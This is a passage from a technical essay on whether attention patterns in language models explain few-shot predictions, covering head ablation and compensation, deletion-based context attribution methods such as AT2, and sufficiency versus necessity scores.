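Suppose head A raises the log-odds of "swam" over "swim" by 2, and when we remove A, a later head B that had contributed nothing contributes 1.5. Removing A then lowers the log-odds by only 0.5, because B makes up for most of the loss. To measure the 2 that A contributed directly, we have to remove A while holding B's output at its original value.

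The tests that select function-vector heads do not show whether other heads would compensate for a removed one, because a head can improve the answer in a scrambled prompt even if the model would do just as well without it in a normal one. Small effects from removing single heads, like those Gao and Gao measured, could occur either because other heads compensate or because many heads each make a small contribution.

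Wang and colleagues find that their function vectors are close to a weighted sum of contributions from single demonstrations, but they do not rule out competition between tasks in later layers. The heads could favor the past tense while later layers still favor copying.

Attention can also look nearly the same whether or not the model gets the answer right. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word. At the point where the model chose its next word, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so a few heads could still have differed.

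### Scoring attention against deletion

The most direct way to check an attention pattern is to delete parts of the prompt and see whether the heavily attended parts matter most. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) defines deletion inside the model. Each context token gets a number $w_j$ between 0 and 1, and every head in every layer uses weights of the form

$$\alpha_{ij}(w) = \frac{(1-w_j)\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l (1-w_l)\,e^{s_{il}}}$$

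Setting $w_j = 1$ removes the token from both sums and keeps all other tokens in their positions. Because the mask applies in every layer, it also blocks indirect routes, such as the one from "let" through "made". Masking only the links to the final token would leave those routes open.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used this kind of deletion to learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, scores part $i$ of the context by

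$$r_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_h(i)$$

where $A_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the response. Setting all the $\theta_h$ equal gives ordinary average attention. To learn better coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and deleted random halves of the context 32 times for each. They then chose the $\theta_h$ whose scores best predicted how the probability of the response changed.

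They evaluated the scores on new examples by measuring how much the response's log-probability dropped when they deleted the five highest-scoring parts, and by computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects over many random deletions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on question answering and news summarization. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, tracing its answers back to its intermediate reasoning.

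AT2 beat average attention and gradients throughout, and did about as well as a method that runs many new deletions for every example. Average attention was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, but one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the answer.

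AT2 uses only attention weights, so the weights evidently contain much information about influence. Averaging over heads hides this information, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to study selected heads, although they selected them differently. AT2's coefficients also transferred well from general instructions to specific tasks, so they are not fitted to just one kind of text.

But a head's attention can predict which tokens influence the output even when other heads cause that influence. Also, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested documents and reasoning steps, not demonstrations. In the closest comparison for demonstrations, Jiao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a head's attention to a demonstration and how much corrupting that demonstration changed the head's output.

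Scores that include the values can identify what a prediction depends on when the model's design makes contributions explicit. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) studies models that predict the next word from a weighted sum of "sense" vectors for the words in the context, a simple sum that standard transformers lack. Removing the ten senses with the largest contributions lowered the log-probability of the right word by 3.7, making that word about 40 times less likely, while removing ten random senses lowered the log-probability by 0.01. In these models 45% of the total weight is negative, so a word can count against a prediction, which ordinary softmax weights cannot show.

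### When deletion misses a demonstration

Deletion has its own blind spot. Consider a prompt with two informative pairs:

> let: let, make: made, take: took, swim:

Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time with "make: made", "take: took" or both, and 20% of the time with neither. Deleting either pair alone doesn't change accuracy, but deleting both lowers it by 70 percentage points. Each pair is sufficient for 90% accuracy and neither is necessary, so a test that deletes one pair at a time would give both a score of zero. The Shapley value of each pair would be 35 points.

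Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure the two properties separately. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy with the full context, with none, with only the top-scoring parts, or with those parts removed, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{only top}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{top removed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

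In Llama 3 8B, the top part chosen by the existing method TokenShapley had a sufficiency of 0.46 but a necessity of only 0.06. The parts chosen by another method, TracLLM, had a sufficiency of 0.50 and a necessity of 0.75. So the pattern in the past-tense example also occurs in practice, and methods differ in which kind of importance they find.

Their main concern is knowledge that a model already has in its weights. A passage can support the right answer and still score near zero, because the model would have given that answer without it. Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the source material and found that the rankings changed considerably. They consider this a flaw in the methods, since the passage still supports the answer equally well. But if the score is meant to measure what caused the answer, it should change, because the model now depends less on the passage.

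Few-shot prompts are an intermediate case, because the model learned the past tense of "swim" during training. Deleting a demonstration therefore measures how much the model relied on it to identify the task, not where the word "swam" came from.

### What a reader needs besides the attention pattern

The claim that the model used "make: made" to answer "swam" needs evidence from the original prompt, not only from injected vectors. The most useful test would replace the pair with an ambiguous one of the same length, such as "put: put", and measure the change in the log-odds of "swam" over "swim". Unlike deleting the pair, replacing it keeps the number and positions of the demonstrations the same. As a control, one could replace it with another informative pair, such as "take: took". The log-odds should change little if the answer depends on the rule and not on the particular verb.

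That test covers every route from the demonstration to the answer. To connect it with a particular attention pattern, one also needs:

- the weighted value vectors $\alpha_j f_j$ of the demonstration's tokens, including whether they point toward "swam"
- the effect of cutting only the links from the final colon to that demonstration, in only the heads whose attention is on display
- the same cut with later heads held at their original outputs, in case they compensate
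- a comparison with the uncontextualized run, to see how much of what the heads read came from other demonstrations

If cutting those links changes the answer about as much as replacing the pair does, the heads' direct attention to the pair is a good explanation. If it changes the answer much less, the model may still have used the pair, but mostly by another route. If neither test changes the answer, one should remove all the informative pairs at once before concluding that the model ignored them.
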